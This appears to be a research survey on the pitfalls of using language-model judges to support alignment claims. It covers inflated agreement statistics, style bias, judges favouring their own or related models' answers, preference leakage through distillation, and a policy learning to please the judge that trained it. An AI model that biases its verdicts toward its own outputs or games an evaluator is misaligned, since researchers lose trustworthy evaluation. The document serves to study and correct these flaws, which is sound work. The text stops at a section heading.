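Papers sometimes describe agreement in stronger terms than their numbers support. *AppellateGen* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used DeepSeek-V3.2 to score appeal court judgments drafted by language models, and asked four legal experts to review 50 cases. It calls the agreement between the model judge and the experts "robust", but the coefficients range from about 0.4 to 0.8.

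| What the judge assessed | Statistic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the appeal succeeded | Cohen's kappa | 0.452 |
| Consistency with the real verdict | Rank correlation | 0.770 |
| Logical reasoning | Rank correlation | 0.710 |
| Use of the law | Rank correlation | 0.630 |
| Consistency with the facts | Rank correlation | 0.453 |

They describe the kappa as "substantial" agreement, but on the commonly used Landis and Koch scale, which Han and colleagues also follow, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are moderate and "substantial" begins at 0.61. They also describe all four correlations as strong or very strong, though 0.453 is moderate by the conventions in *Judge's Verdict*.

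The small *p*-values they cite show only that the true correlations are unlikely to be zero. If each case supplied one pair of scores, the 95% interval for the correlation on facts runs from about 0.2 to 0.65. They do not report how much the experts agreed with one another on these cases, so readers cannot tell whether the judge did badly on facts or the experts also disagreed. This matters because they report higher fact scores as one of the gains from their new method.

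### Agreement on close pairs

Average agreement can be high because most of the sample is easy. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied this with 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena, each with four answers from similar Llama models. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with the dataset's reference scores, then checked how well GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers.

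The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.47 across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same question. The overall figure was higher because some questions drew better answers from every model, and both sets of scores reflected that. Knowing which questions get better answers does not help to choose between two answers to the same question. The judge picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and achieved 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice.

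Adding deliberately bad answers to the sample raised the overall correlation to 0.82 without making the judge any better at telling similar answers apart. Excluding ties, it correctly ordered 98% of the pairs that included a deliberately bad answer, but only 68% of the pairs of similar answers.

Part of the problem was the scoring format. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs of similar answers tied. In a separate test on 7,000 pairs, asking GPT-5 to compare the two answers directly cut ties from 60% to 4%. Agreement with the reference, counting each tie as half an agreement, rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. Among pairs that had previously tied, accuracy still varied with the gap between the reference scores, from 66% for small gaps to 94% for large ones.

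Landesberg acknowledges that the reference scores are only a proxy for quality, so these results show more about how agreement figures behave than about how well GPT-5 matches people. Picking the best answer to one question is also harder than comparing two models on average, and Landesberg accepts overall correlation as a reasonable measure for comparing models. Averaging over hundreds of questions reduces random errors, but not errors that favour one policy. An author who compares a policy with its own starting model should therefore measure agreement on pairs of answers from those two models, and report results separately for pairs on which people were divided.

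### Preference and measured quality

Even if a judge agrees with people about which answer is better, its preferences may not show that a policy has become safer or more accurate. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) reported in *Style Outweighs Substance* that judge preferences did not correlate with measured safety, world knowledge or instruction following. To find out why, they asked the Arena-Hard judge to rate five qualities as well as give an overall preference. Across models, the overall score correlated almost perfectly with style (0.999, averaged over four judges), less with correctness (0.881) and safety (0.727), and barely with conciseness (0.114).

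They then altered the answers of their best-scoring model. Changing one important fact in each answer lowered the model's score by 13%, while making the tone sarcastic lowered it by 96%.

These experiments do not cleanly isolate the effect of style. The same judge rated style and gave the overall verdict, so a general preference for an answer could have raised both. The sarcastic versions also changed the whole answer, while the wrong versions changed one fact. The judges date from 2023 and 2024, so the penalties may differ in size for current models.

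A comparison of eight leading models avoids the first two problems because it uses separate benchmarks. HELM and LiveBench are collections of tests with known answers.

| | Correlation with HELM | Correlation with LiveBench |
|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard (model judge) | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Chatbot Arena (votes by people) | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Neither the human ranking nor the judge's ranking matched the test results closely, and the judge's was further off. Eight models are too few for precise estimates.

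Feuer and colleagues responded by building SOS-Bench from 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction following and safety, all with known answers. In their comparison of training methods, the amount and variety of supervised fine-tuning data predicted improvement best. The practice they criticised continues in the 2026 papers that rest their claims on AlpacaEval 2.

### When people are a poor standard

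One objection is that people are unreliable too. In most of the datasets of preferences between generated outputs that Omar and colleagues tested, human agreement was below 0.2. Vague questions and careless work cause some of this disagreement, and better preparation can reduce it. Han and colleagues' annotators had to reach 80% accuracy in a trial of 350 tasks before starting the real work, and they had a reference answer to mark against.

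Some disagreement among annotators reflects real differences of opinion, and a majority vote hides it. Omar and colleagues looked at a dataset of conversation safety that recorded the annotators' age, education, gender and race. Four judges passed when the test pooled all annotators, but only one of them passed in every group. The other three all failed among Latinx annotators. An author who claims that a policy matches what people want should say which people, and test the judge on each group the claim covers.

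The tastes and mistakes that people and judges share are harder to deal with. If both prefer long answers, as earlier studies found, their agreement will be high and the preference will go unnoticed. A rater without the time or knowledge to check a confident, well-written answer may also choose it when it is wrong, and a judge that makes the same mistake will look accurate. Adding more raters of the same kind would not help, and Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that the judge shares with people.

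The right standard depends on the claim. If an author says that users like the new answers better, those users' votes are the best evidence. A claim about correctness needs an answer key, a program that runs or a proof that a computer can check. Where no such test exists and lay readers cannot spot the errors, as in much of medicine and law, qualified experts should judge the answers, with enough time to look things up. The author should still measure how often the experts agree with each other, since physicians often disagreed on HealthBench. If the claim is that a policy helps people do something, such as fix a fault or understand a diagnosis, the author should measure whether they managed to do it.

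## Testing whether a judge favours its own answers

A judge can agree well with people on average and still be too generous to one model's answers, possibly its own. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own answer over an equally good answer by another model. A judge may often choose its own answers because they are better, so doing so does not prove self-preference. If a model writes the better answer in 70% of comparisons, a perfect judge would pick that model 70% of the time, even if the judge were the same model. A test therefore needs independent evidence of which answer was better.

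### From score gaps to answer keys

Early studies mostly measured the gap between the scores a judge gave its own answers and those it gave others' answers. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) investigated what causes this gap, using news summaries. They fine-tuned models to recognise their own summaries and found that self-preference rose roughly in line with this ability. The fine-tuned models slightly preferred their old summaries to their new ones, so better writing did not explain the result. But a score gap can still reflect real differences in quality as well as favouritism.

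Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics, multiple-choice and programming questions with checkable answers to separate bias from justified preference. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models, with each pair shown in both orders. To measure bias, the researchers looked at questions that only one of the two models had answered correctly. They called a judge's vote for its own answer legitimate if that answer was right and harmful if it was wrong.

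Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and they were usually right to. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it was right 97% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because such cases were rare.

### Comparing a judge with gold judgments

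Most alignment claims concern open-ended answers, which have no answer key. For these, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the majority verdict of three other language models as a "gold" judgment. Their DBG score is the difference between two win rates for the same answers:

$$\text{DBG} = \text{win rate from the judge itself} - \text{win rate from the gold judges}$$

In one contest against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B slightly underrated its own answers, giving them a win rate of 52.3% when the gold win rate was 54.5%. The Llama model gave them 50.0%, so comparing the two judges without the gold rate would have suggested that the Qwen model mildly favoured itself.

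The gold judges matched human verdicts on 74 of 100 questions from AlpacaEval. The win rate on that sample was 66% based on the gold judges' verdicts and 63% based on the human ones, so a DBG score of two or three points could come from errors in the gold judgments.

Larger models had lower scores. Against Llama-3.1-70B, the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with 0.5 billion parameters, scored 41.7 points and the 14-billion-parameter version scored 2.1. But the smallest model may simply have been a poor judge. If it had picked answers at random, it would have given itself a win rate of about 50%. If it deserved to win only 8% of the time against a much stronger opponent, random picking alone would produce a DBG score of about 42.

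### Separating self-preference from ordinary error

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this problem. They began by splitting the overall bias into two parts:

$$\text{bias} = \underbrace{(1-A)\,w}_{\text{unearned credit}} - \underbrace{A\,(1-r)}_{\text{unrecognised merit}}$$

Here *A* is the judge's accuracy at the task, measured as the share of comparisons in which its own answer is better. The judge votes for its own answer at rate *w* when that answer is worse and at rate *r* when it is better.

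Suppose *A* is 0.6, *w* is 0.4 and *r* is 0.9. Unearned credit is (1 − 0.6) × 0.4, or 0.16, and unrecognised merit is 0.6 × (1 − 0.9), or 0.06. The bias is the difference, 0.10, so the judge reports a win rate of 70% instead of the true 60%.

A judge that could not solve a problem may also struggle to recognise the right solution, so the 0.16 may not be favouritism. To check, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's worse answer with another model's answer that had also lost to the same opponent. They measured how much more often the judge voted for its own worse answer than for the replacement.

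If the judge in the example voted for the replacements 35% of the time, self-preference would account for only 5 of the 40 percentage points in *w*. The win rate would still be 10 points too high, but self-preference would add only 2 of those points (0.4 × 0.05). The other 8 would come from ordinary error, assuming the judge recognised good answers equally well whoever wrote them.

The control reversed the trend with model size on AlpacaEval. The table shows Qwen2.5 judges comparing answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B. The rate for the replacements is the rate for the judge's own answers minus the excess that Roytburg and colleagues report.

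| Judge size (parameters) | Votes for own worse answer | Votes for another model's worse answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| 7 billion | 35.8% | 32.5% | 3.3 |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge was close to guessing and showed no self-preference. The larger judges made fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes favoured their own answers.

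Roytburg and colleagues reran the set-ups of four earlier studies, including the three described above, and 51% of the findings remained significant. They attribute 89.6% of measured self-preference to the judge's uncertainty in their introduction, and they say in their conclusion that only 10.4% exceeds the control. The wording of their abstract is misleading because it suggests that the findings that remained significant account for 89.6% of all self-preference.

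The detailed results support the introduction and conclusion. The judge favoured its own worse answers significantly more than other models' worse answers in 28 of 54 combinations of judge and dataset (52%). The 89.6% figure matches the average share of the original rate that the control removed, excluding the four combinations that involved news summaries.

That average makes the remaining bias look smaller than it often was. Some judges voted for their own worse answers less often than for the replacements, which counts as a fall of more than 100% and raises the average. In the 28 combinations that remained significant, the control removed about 75% on average, and the excess ranged from 1 to 23 points. Qwen2.5-72B had an excess of 20 points on MATH500, though that estimate is based on only 20 questions. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which were tested on news summaries, the excess was negative.

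The control is imperfect because two answers can lose to the same opponent and still differ in quality. For open-ended tasks, Roytburg and colleagues also relied on other models to judge which answer was better. Their results were similar when they used only replacements from models of about the same ability, or only replacements that made the same mistake as the judge.

### Evidence from newer judges

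Two other 2026 studies found self-preference in more recent models. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether answers met individual criteria that a computer program could also check. When code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to say it had passed if GPT-5 had written the code as it was if an unrelated model had. GPT-5 may fail only on problems that are hard to judge, so they also made the comparison within groups of problems of similar difficulty. The ratio was still between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts overall, so these were large differences in a rare error. On a test of following instructions, only two of the 12 judges showed a statistically significant bias.

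Among the models that Pombal and colleagues tested in several formats, self-preference was much worse when judges compared two answers directly than when they scored each answer separately. This matters for win rates, which usually come from direct comparisons. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored itself 4 to 5 points too high out of 100, measured against the majority vote of five other models and after adjusting for GPT-5's general leniency.

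*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared how a model ranked its own answer with how other models ranked the same answer. Eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote each one. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and stayed about the same when the researchers removed the scoring criteria from the prompt.

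Random error could explain some of these gaps. A judge that ranked answers at random would tend to move bad answers up towards the middle, so a weak model could appear to favour itself. The two Qwen models wrote the lowest-ranked answers, so their gaps are weaker evidence of favouritism. Random error does not explain the gap for Claude Opus 5, because its answers ranked highest and random errors would have moved them down. Its gap of 0.97 was close to the maximum possible, since the other judges placed its answers about second on average.

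Ansari and colleagues found that judges rate their own answers more highly than other models do. People might sometimes agree with those higher ratings, but the team has not finished comparing the rankings with physicians' judgments.

### Causes and attempted fixes

Self-preference is linked to self-recognition, so disguising who wrote an answer may reduce it. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried this on reading-comprehension questions. When they replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, the judge chose its own wrong answers less often. Human raters found the original and altered answers equal in quality. The changes had much less effect on a judge's votes when it was comparing answers from two other models.

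They then tried to remove the style difference entirely by having the judge rewrite the competing answer in its own words. Self-preference increased, apparently because the judges could no longer go by style and instead chose the answer whose content they agreed with. Disguising style cannot fully solve the problem, because a judge that made a mistake when answering may repeat it when judging.

Shared mistakes do not explain all the bias. In one check, Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. Qwen2.5-32B still favoured its own version by about 12 points, averaged over the three tests with answer keys.

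Rewriting both answers in a new style has also reduced the measured bias. When Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both sets of answers in an "attractive" style, the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. But an author who does this is no longer evaluating exactly what the policy wrote, and would need to check that the rewriting doesn't change which answer people prefer.

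Asking the judge to reason before giving its verdict has produced mixed results. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that longer reasoning reduced harmful self-preference. Using the control for ordinary error, Roytburg and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning reduced the excess from 23 points to 10 for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, but raised it from about −3 to 18 for Qwen2.5-14B on MATH500.

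In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead adjusted each judge's ratings towards the consensus of ten judges. On 100 new questions, this raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. They acknowledge that the method could reinforce a bias that most of the judges share.

### The effect of authorship labels

Telling a judge who wrote an answer can itself bias the judge. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this with a task that involved no writing. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story elements from a list of 200. The same models then scored the sets from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence.

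Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own sets higher average scores. Some models had chosen better sets, which nearly every judge scored highly. After adjusting for set quality and each judge's strictness, Chae and colleagues found no significant self-preference on average. But the effect varied considerably between judges, so some may have favoured their own sets while others marked them down.

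They then labelled each set as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, while the true author made almost no difference. Six judges both raised scores for sets labelled as their own and lowered them for sets labelled as another model's. When the researchers repeated the experiment with written research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by 0.20 points on a 10-point scale but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

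In the medical study, by contrast, the average self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places, when Ansari and colleagues labelled every answer with the actual name of the model that wrote it. This may be because a model does not always connect its product name with itself, whereas "your own" is unambiguous. In an earlier experiment, Panickssery and colleagues swapped the source labels on pairs of news summaries, and the self-preference of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed.

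Researchers should therefore leave authorship out of the judge's prompt and check that the answers do not reveal it, for example by naming the model or its developer. Hiding names prevents labels from influencing the judge, but most of the self-preference in the medical study was present without labels.

### Which way the error goes

Self-preference can raise or lower a policy's win rate, depending on which answers the judge wrote. The table assumes the judge favours its own answers.

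| Judge | Baseline | Likely effect on the policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | Another model | Too high |
| The policy's starting model | An unrelated model | Too high, if the policy still resembles the judge |
| The policy's starting model | The same starting model | Too low, though the policy may also benefit from resembling the judge |
| The model that wrote the baseline answers | That same model | Too low |

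The evidence that judges favour closely related models is less clear than the evidence that they favour themselves. In the medical study, judges ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than outside judges did, but that average includes each judge's own answers. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested judges of text and images, found signs of favouritism between different Qwen-based models. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found a family effect among Gemma models but no strong effect among Llama models.

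AlpacaEval 2 belongs in the last row of the table, because GPT-4 Turbo is both its default judge and its baseline. If GPT-4 Turbo favours its own answers, the win rate of every policy unrelated to it will be too low. Comparing two policies against the same baseline removes some of this error, but not if training makes one policy write more like GPT-4 Turbo, as training on GPT-4 Turbo's answers might. The judge's preference for the baseline could then shrink, and that policy's win rate could rise without any improvement that people would notice.

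A judge can also underrate its own answers. On Arena-Hard, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave its own answers a win rate of 26%, compared with an average of 42% across judges. If a judge like that wrote the baseline answers, it would inflate the policy's win rate. A win rate is therefore not necessarily conservative just because the judge wrote the baseline.

### Running the swap test

An author can adapt Roytburg and colleagues' control to test the judge used to calculate a win rate. The steps below apply when the judge also generated the policy's answers.

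1. Use people's verdicts, or an answer key, to find questions on which the policy's answer was worse than the baseline's.
2. For each question, collect answers from several unrelated models, and keep those that people also consider worse than the baseline's answer. Where possible, match them to the policy's answer in length and in how far they fall short.
3. Ask the judge to compare the policy's answer with the baseline's, and each replacement with the baseline's. Use both orders and no authorship labels.
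4. For each question, subtract the judge's average vote for the replacements from its vote for the policy's answer. The mean of these differences is the excess, and a paired *t*-test shows whether it is distinguishable from zero.
5. Repeat the test on questions where the policy's answer was better, using replacements that also beat the baseline. A judge can inflate a win rate by recognising its own good answers more reliably than other models' good answers.

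If the judge wrote the baseline's answers, the author should replace those answers instead and keep the policy's answers fixed. If the judge is the policy's starting model, the original steps still work and show whether the judge favours the policy over unrelated models that did equally well.

The test needs more human labels than an ordinary agreement check, because people must also compare the replacements with the baseline. It also needs enough questions to detect a bias as small as the claimed gain. If the differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, a sample of 100 questions gives a standard error of 4 points, so an excess of less than about 8 points could be due to chance. Estimating the excess to within 3 points with 95% confidence would take nearly 700 questions.

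## Training data written by the judge or its relatives

Developers often use distillation, which means training a smaller model (the student) on a larger model's answers. The student picks up the larger model's style along with some of its knowledge. If the larger model or a related model then judges the student, it may favour the student's answers for their familiar style, even though it did not write them.

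Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named and measured this problem in *Preference Leakage*. They define preference leakage as a judge scoring a student model higher than an equally capable but unrelated judge would, because the judge is related to the model that generated the student's training data. The student and the judge can come from different companies, so their names may not reveal the link.

Li and colleagues studied three relationships between the generator and the judge:

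- They are the same model.
- One derives from the other, through fine-tuning or through training on its outputs.
- They belong to the same family, such as two versions of GPT, and probably share much of their design and training data.

### The main experiment

Li and colleagues used Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B as the students. They chose the versions without chat training because the chat versions might already have learned from some other model's answers. They had GPT-4o, Gemini-1.5-flash and LLaMA-3.3-70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They then fine-tuned each student separately on each set of answers, which produced three versions of each student.

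The versions of each student competed in pairs on the questions from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, with the three generators as judges. The leakage score for a pair uses the two judges that had generated the contestants' training data. If $W_{ij}$ is the win rate that judge *j* gives to the student of model *i*, and $\bar{W}_i$ is the average of the two judges' win rates for that student, then

$$\text{leakage score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{W_{ii}-\bar{W}_i}{\bar{W}_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar{W}_j}{\bar{W}_j}\right)$$

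Suppose GPT-4o gives its own student a win rate of 60% and Gemini's student 40%, while Gemini gives them 45% and 55%. The GPT-4o student averages 52.5%, and GPT-4o's figure is 7.5 points above that, or 14.3% of the average. Gemini's student averages 47.5%, and Gemini's figure is also 7.5 points higher, or 15.8% of the average. The leakage score is the mean of the two percentages, about 15%. In a fairly even contest without ties, the score is close to the gap between the two judges' win rates for the same student, which is 15 percentage points here.

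In the real contest between these two Mistral students on AlpacaEval 2, GPT-4o's student had a win rate of 55.1% with GPT-4o as the judge and 36.8% with Gemini as the judge, so each student won when its own teacher was judging. The score was 18.4%.

| Student | Generators and judges | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
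| Mistral-7B | LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 13.1% | 19.8% | 16.4% |
| Mistral-7B | GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | −1.5% | 1.4% | −0.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5 | 37.1% | 18.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini-1.5 | 25.4% | 18.4% | 21.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 | 1.0% | 2.3% | 1.7% |

On Arena-Hard, leakage was statistically significant in all four contests that involved Gemini, but not in the other two. Its exact size is less certain, because the 28.7% in the first row rose to 38.7% when Li and colleagues reworded the judges' prompt.

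These scores probably overstate what one related judge would add to an ordinary win rate, because each judge in a contest had its own student. If GPT-4o and Gemini were equally biased in the AlpacaEval 2 contest, each would account for about 9 of the 18 points between them.

### Why GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 show almost none

One possible explanation is that LLaMA-3.3 barely favours its own students. Its scores were also near zero when Li and colleagues paired it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (−3.5% with Mistral and 0.9% with Qwen). But GPT-4o scored 10% to 12% when paired with Claude, so it seems to favour its own students in some contests, and an unbiased LLaMA judge would not cancel that preference.

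GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.3 may also reward the same features, or their students may write alike. In either case, the judges will agree about which student won and the leakage score will be near zero. Both judges could still overrate the two students against a baseline that writes differently, so a low leakage score for a pair of judges is not evidence that either one is safe to use.

### What makes leakage larger or smaller

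Li and colleagues varied the link between the judge and the training data, using Mistral-7B with GPT-4o and Gemini.

| Link between judge and student | Average score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A student of the judge wrote them, using the same prompts | 19.3% |
| A student of the judge wrote them, using new prompts | 22.3% |
| A model from the judge's series wrote them | 8.9% |
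| A model from another series in the judge's family wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only ranked pairs of answers, for DPO | 5.2% |
| The judge's answers served as examples in the prompt, without training | −2.7% |

The second and third rows show that a judge's preferences can persist through an extra generation of training. Data from an obscure open model could therefore still be a problem if that model had learned from the judge.

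The 2.8% for different series may understate the preference, because the judges, GPT-3.5-turbo and Gemini-1.0-pro, were older and weaker than the generators. A judge that makes more random errors shows less of any preference it has. In a later test, Li and colleagues had to replace Gemini-1.5 with Gemini-2.0 as a judge, and the score for GPT-4o and Gemini was still 17.5%.

The DPO result came from a different training method, and the judge had ranked the answers instead of writing them. Either change could explain the lower score. Many of the alignment papers discussed earlier resemble this case, because they train on UltraFeedback, which GPT-4 scored, and report win rates from GPT-4 Turbo. The result suggests that leakage through rankings is smaller than leakage through text, but does not rule out leakage through rankings. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also reports that a judge's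 traits can reach a policy through scores alone.

Li and colleagues kept the training set at 30,000 examples and varied the share written by the judge from 10% to 70%. The rest came from humans or other models. Leakage rose with the judge's share, and they found no threshold below which it disappeared. Leakage was generally greater in smaller student models than in larger ones, perhaps because smaller models learn surface features more easily than substance.

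Leakage was lowest on mathematics questions, which have definite answers, and higher on writing and programming. It was also higher when the judge's reasons concerned fairness rather than completeness. Claims about alignment usually depend on the more subjective qualities, so they are particularly vulnerable to leakage.

### Error or a difference in taste

The leakage score measures how much two judges disagree and cannot show which one is wrong. GPT-4o might score detailed answers higher and Gemini brief ones, and models trained on each judge's outputs might pick up its preference. Neither preference is a mistake in itself, but an alignment claim is about what people want, so a preference that people do not share inflates a win rate just as an error does.

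Human verdicts are needed to tell which judge is closer to human preferences. Li and colleagues had three annotators compare the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval 2 questions and took the majority verdict. Measured against these verdicts, Gemini favoured its own students most, followed by GPT-4o and then LLaMA-3.3. So at least some of the disagreement between the judges arose because their verdicts departed from human preferences. But a win rate based on 100 questions has a standard error of up to 5 points, so this sample gives only a rough estimate of how much each judge contributes to an 18-point gap between two of them.

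Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) also found that model judges favor their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, they had Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi models judge one another's answers. To avoid mistaking quality for bias, they compared different judges' support for the same model's answers. Judges from that model's family gave it 3.4 to 8.4 points more support than judges from the other families did.

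Awuni and colleagues then added blind human verdicts to a regression that predicted the judges' choices. If judges favoured their relatives' answers because those answers were better, the effect of a shared family should have shrunk, but its coefficient rose slightly, from 0.370 to 0.382. The human labels were noisy, with a kappa of 0.48 between the two annotators, so they could have missed small differences in quality. The study also involved no distillation, and its result applies only to the family relationship.

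Familiarity may be part of the cause. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could more easily predict text from models in their own family, and accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. Training a student on a judge's answers could also make the student's text more predictable to that judge.

Human labels are most useful alongside judges that have no link to the policy. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for testing judges, measures how much more a judge prefers a related model than people do, then subtracts the same excess for six control judges. An author should report both excesses. Suppose people give a policy a win rate of 50%, the control judges 56% and the related judge 62%. The related judge's win rate is 12 points too high. Six of those points come from tastes that the model judges share, and the other six are specific to the related judge. If every judge sees the same comparisons,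 the human win rate cancels out of the subtraction, so reporting only the 6-point difference would leave out half the inflation.

Not every study finds leakage. DeShong and colleagues trained dental hygiene tutors on up to 3,800 examples written by Claude Sonnet 5, then had Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol score the tutors. If Sonnet 5.5 favoured Sonnet 5's influence, its scores should have risen relative to GPT-6.1 Sol's as the training set grew. None of the qualities scored showed this pattern in both tutors. Of the 14 changes measured, three were significant in the predicted direction and six in the opposite direction.

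This is weak evidence against leakage, because even the smallest training set held about 900 examples, all written by Claude. The tutors may have already learned Claude's style from those examples, so more data would have taught them little more of it. DeShong and colleagues also call GPT-6.1 Sol an imperfect control, because its scores were unusual on several measures.

### Attempts to remove the bias

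Rewriting the answers reduced leakage between some judges. Li and colleagues had Qwen-3-8B rewrite the students' answers to neutralise their style, format or wording while keeping the meaning. Neutralising style cut the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising format cut it to 9.8%. For LLaMA-3.3 and Gemini, both changes lowered it only from about 19% to 15%, and neutralising wording had almost no effect.

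They also tested five remedies by comparing GPT-4's verdicts with human ones on pairs that included an answer from a related student such as Vicuna or Alpaca. They measured differential error as "error bias", the rate at which the judge wrongly grants a win to the side it is suspected of favouring, minus the rate at which it wrongly denies that side a win. Before any remedy, error bias was 17.8 points, which would give a policy that people preferred half the time a win rate of about 59%.

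| Remedy | Error bias (points) |
|---|---|
| None | 17.8 |
| Warning the judge against bias | 18.3 |
| Asking for step-by-step reasoning | 15.6 |
| Paraphrasing | 18.7 |
| Subtracting one overall estimate of the bias | 20.7 |
| Subtracting an estimate based on similar examples | 7.3 |

Only the last remedy made much difference, and it left over a third of the bias. It is also unclear how much of the 17.8 points was leakage. The appendix describes each pair as an answer from GPT-4 and one from a student model. If that is right, GPT-4's preference for its own text could be responsible.

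Asking the judge whether it recognises its students does not help either. When shown two answers and asked which came from its student, the best judge was right 52% of the time. A small classifier trained to identify which of the three students had written an answer was right 82% of the time, so the answers contained traces of their source that the judges could not reliably identify.

Choosing an unrelated judge from the start is more dependable. In *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking*, Nahhas, Cai and colleagues (2026) used one model family to score their training data and another to evaluate the results. They also kept the evaluation judge out of every development decision, including when to stop training and how to word prompts.

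### The provenance check

Choosing an unrelated judge depends on knowing where the tested model's training data came from. *CoEval* (2026), a method for ranking models, bars any judge made by the same company as the tested model. That rule would still allow GPT-4o to judge a Mistral model trained entirely on GPT-4o's answers.

1. List every model that wrote, rewrote, filtered, scored or ranked the policy's training data, with its exact version and the share of the data it affected. Include the data behind the starting model. OLMo 2, for example, is an open model whose developers fine-tuned it partly on GPT-4o's responses.
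2. List the judge's version, its family, the models it derives from and any models whose outputs it learned from.
3. Compare the lists and record each match as the same model, a derived model or the same family, along with its role. Writing the answers is the most serious role on present evidence.
4. Repeat the comparison for the baseline. If the policy and baseline have the same link to the judge, some of the bias may cancel. If only the baseline has a link, the policy's win rate may be too low.

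If the policy was trained on data written by the judge or a related model and the baseline was not, the author should use an unrelated judge for the main result, or collect human verdicts on a sample and report how much the related judge's verdicts differ from them.

The lists will often have gaps, because developers rarely disclose all their training data and may have reasons to hide some of it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude to improve their own models. If that is right, a policy trained on answers from one of those companies' models could be related to a Claude judge without the policy's developer knowing. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that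 new defences had cut the data collected this way by 90% to 99%, but these defences do not change models already trained.

Researchers can sometimes identify an undisclosed teacher from a model's writing. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that simple text similarity was little better than guessing, but grammatical patterns identified the right teacher among five candidates about 50% to 70% of the time. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) improved on this by comparing how similar a student was to each candidate with how similar the candidates were to one another. This method identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of all 12 public models tested, even though other groups had trained those models further. In a separate test on 38 students, it identified the teacher of 33, and it never named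 a wrong teacher when the true teacher was not among the candidates.

The method can only identify a teacher that is among the candidates, and it works poorly when several candidates are closely related. Jang and colleagues also warn that later training can erase the traces, so failing to detect a teacher does not prove that a model had none. Tests of a model's weights do not solve this problem. For example, the test in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) identifies fine-tuned copies but is designed to distinguish them from distilled models, and distillation is the link that matters here. When a developer has not disclosed a model's training data, an author should record the link to the judge as unknown and check the win rate against human verdicts.

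## Using the same judge for training and evaluation

Training on a judge's scores can teach a policy to produce what that judge rates highly, even if the judge generated none of the training data. If the same judge then evaluates the policy, a higher win rate doesn't show whether the policy has improved or has only learned to match the judge's preferences.

### How training changes a judge's error rate

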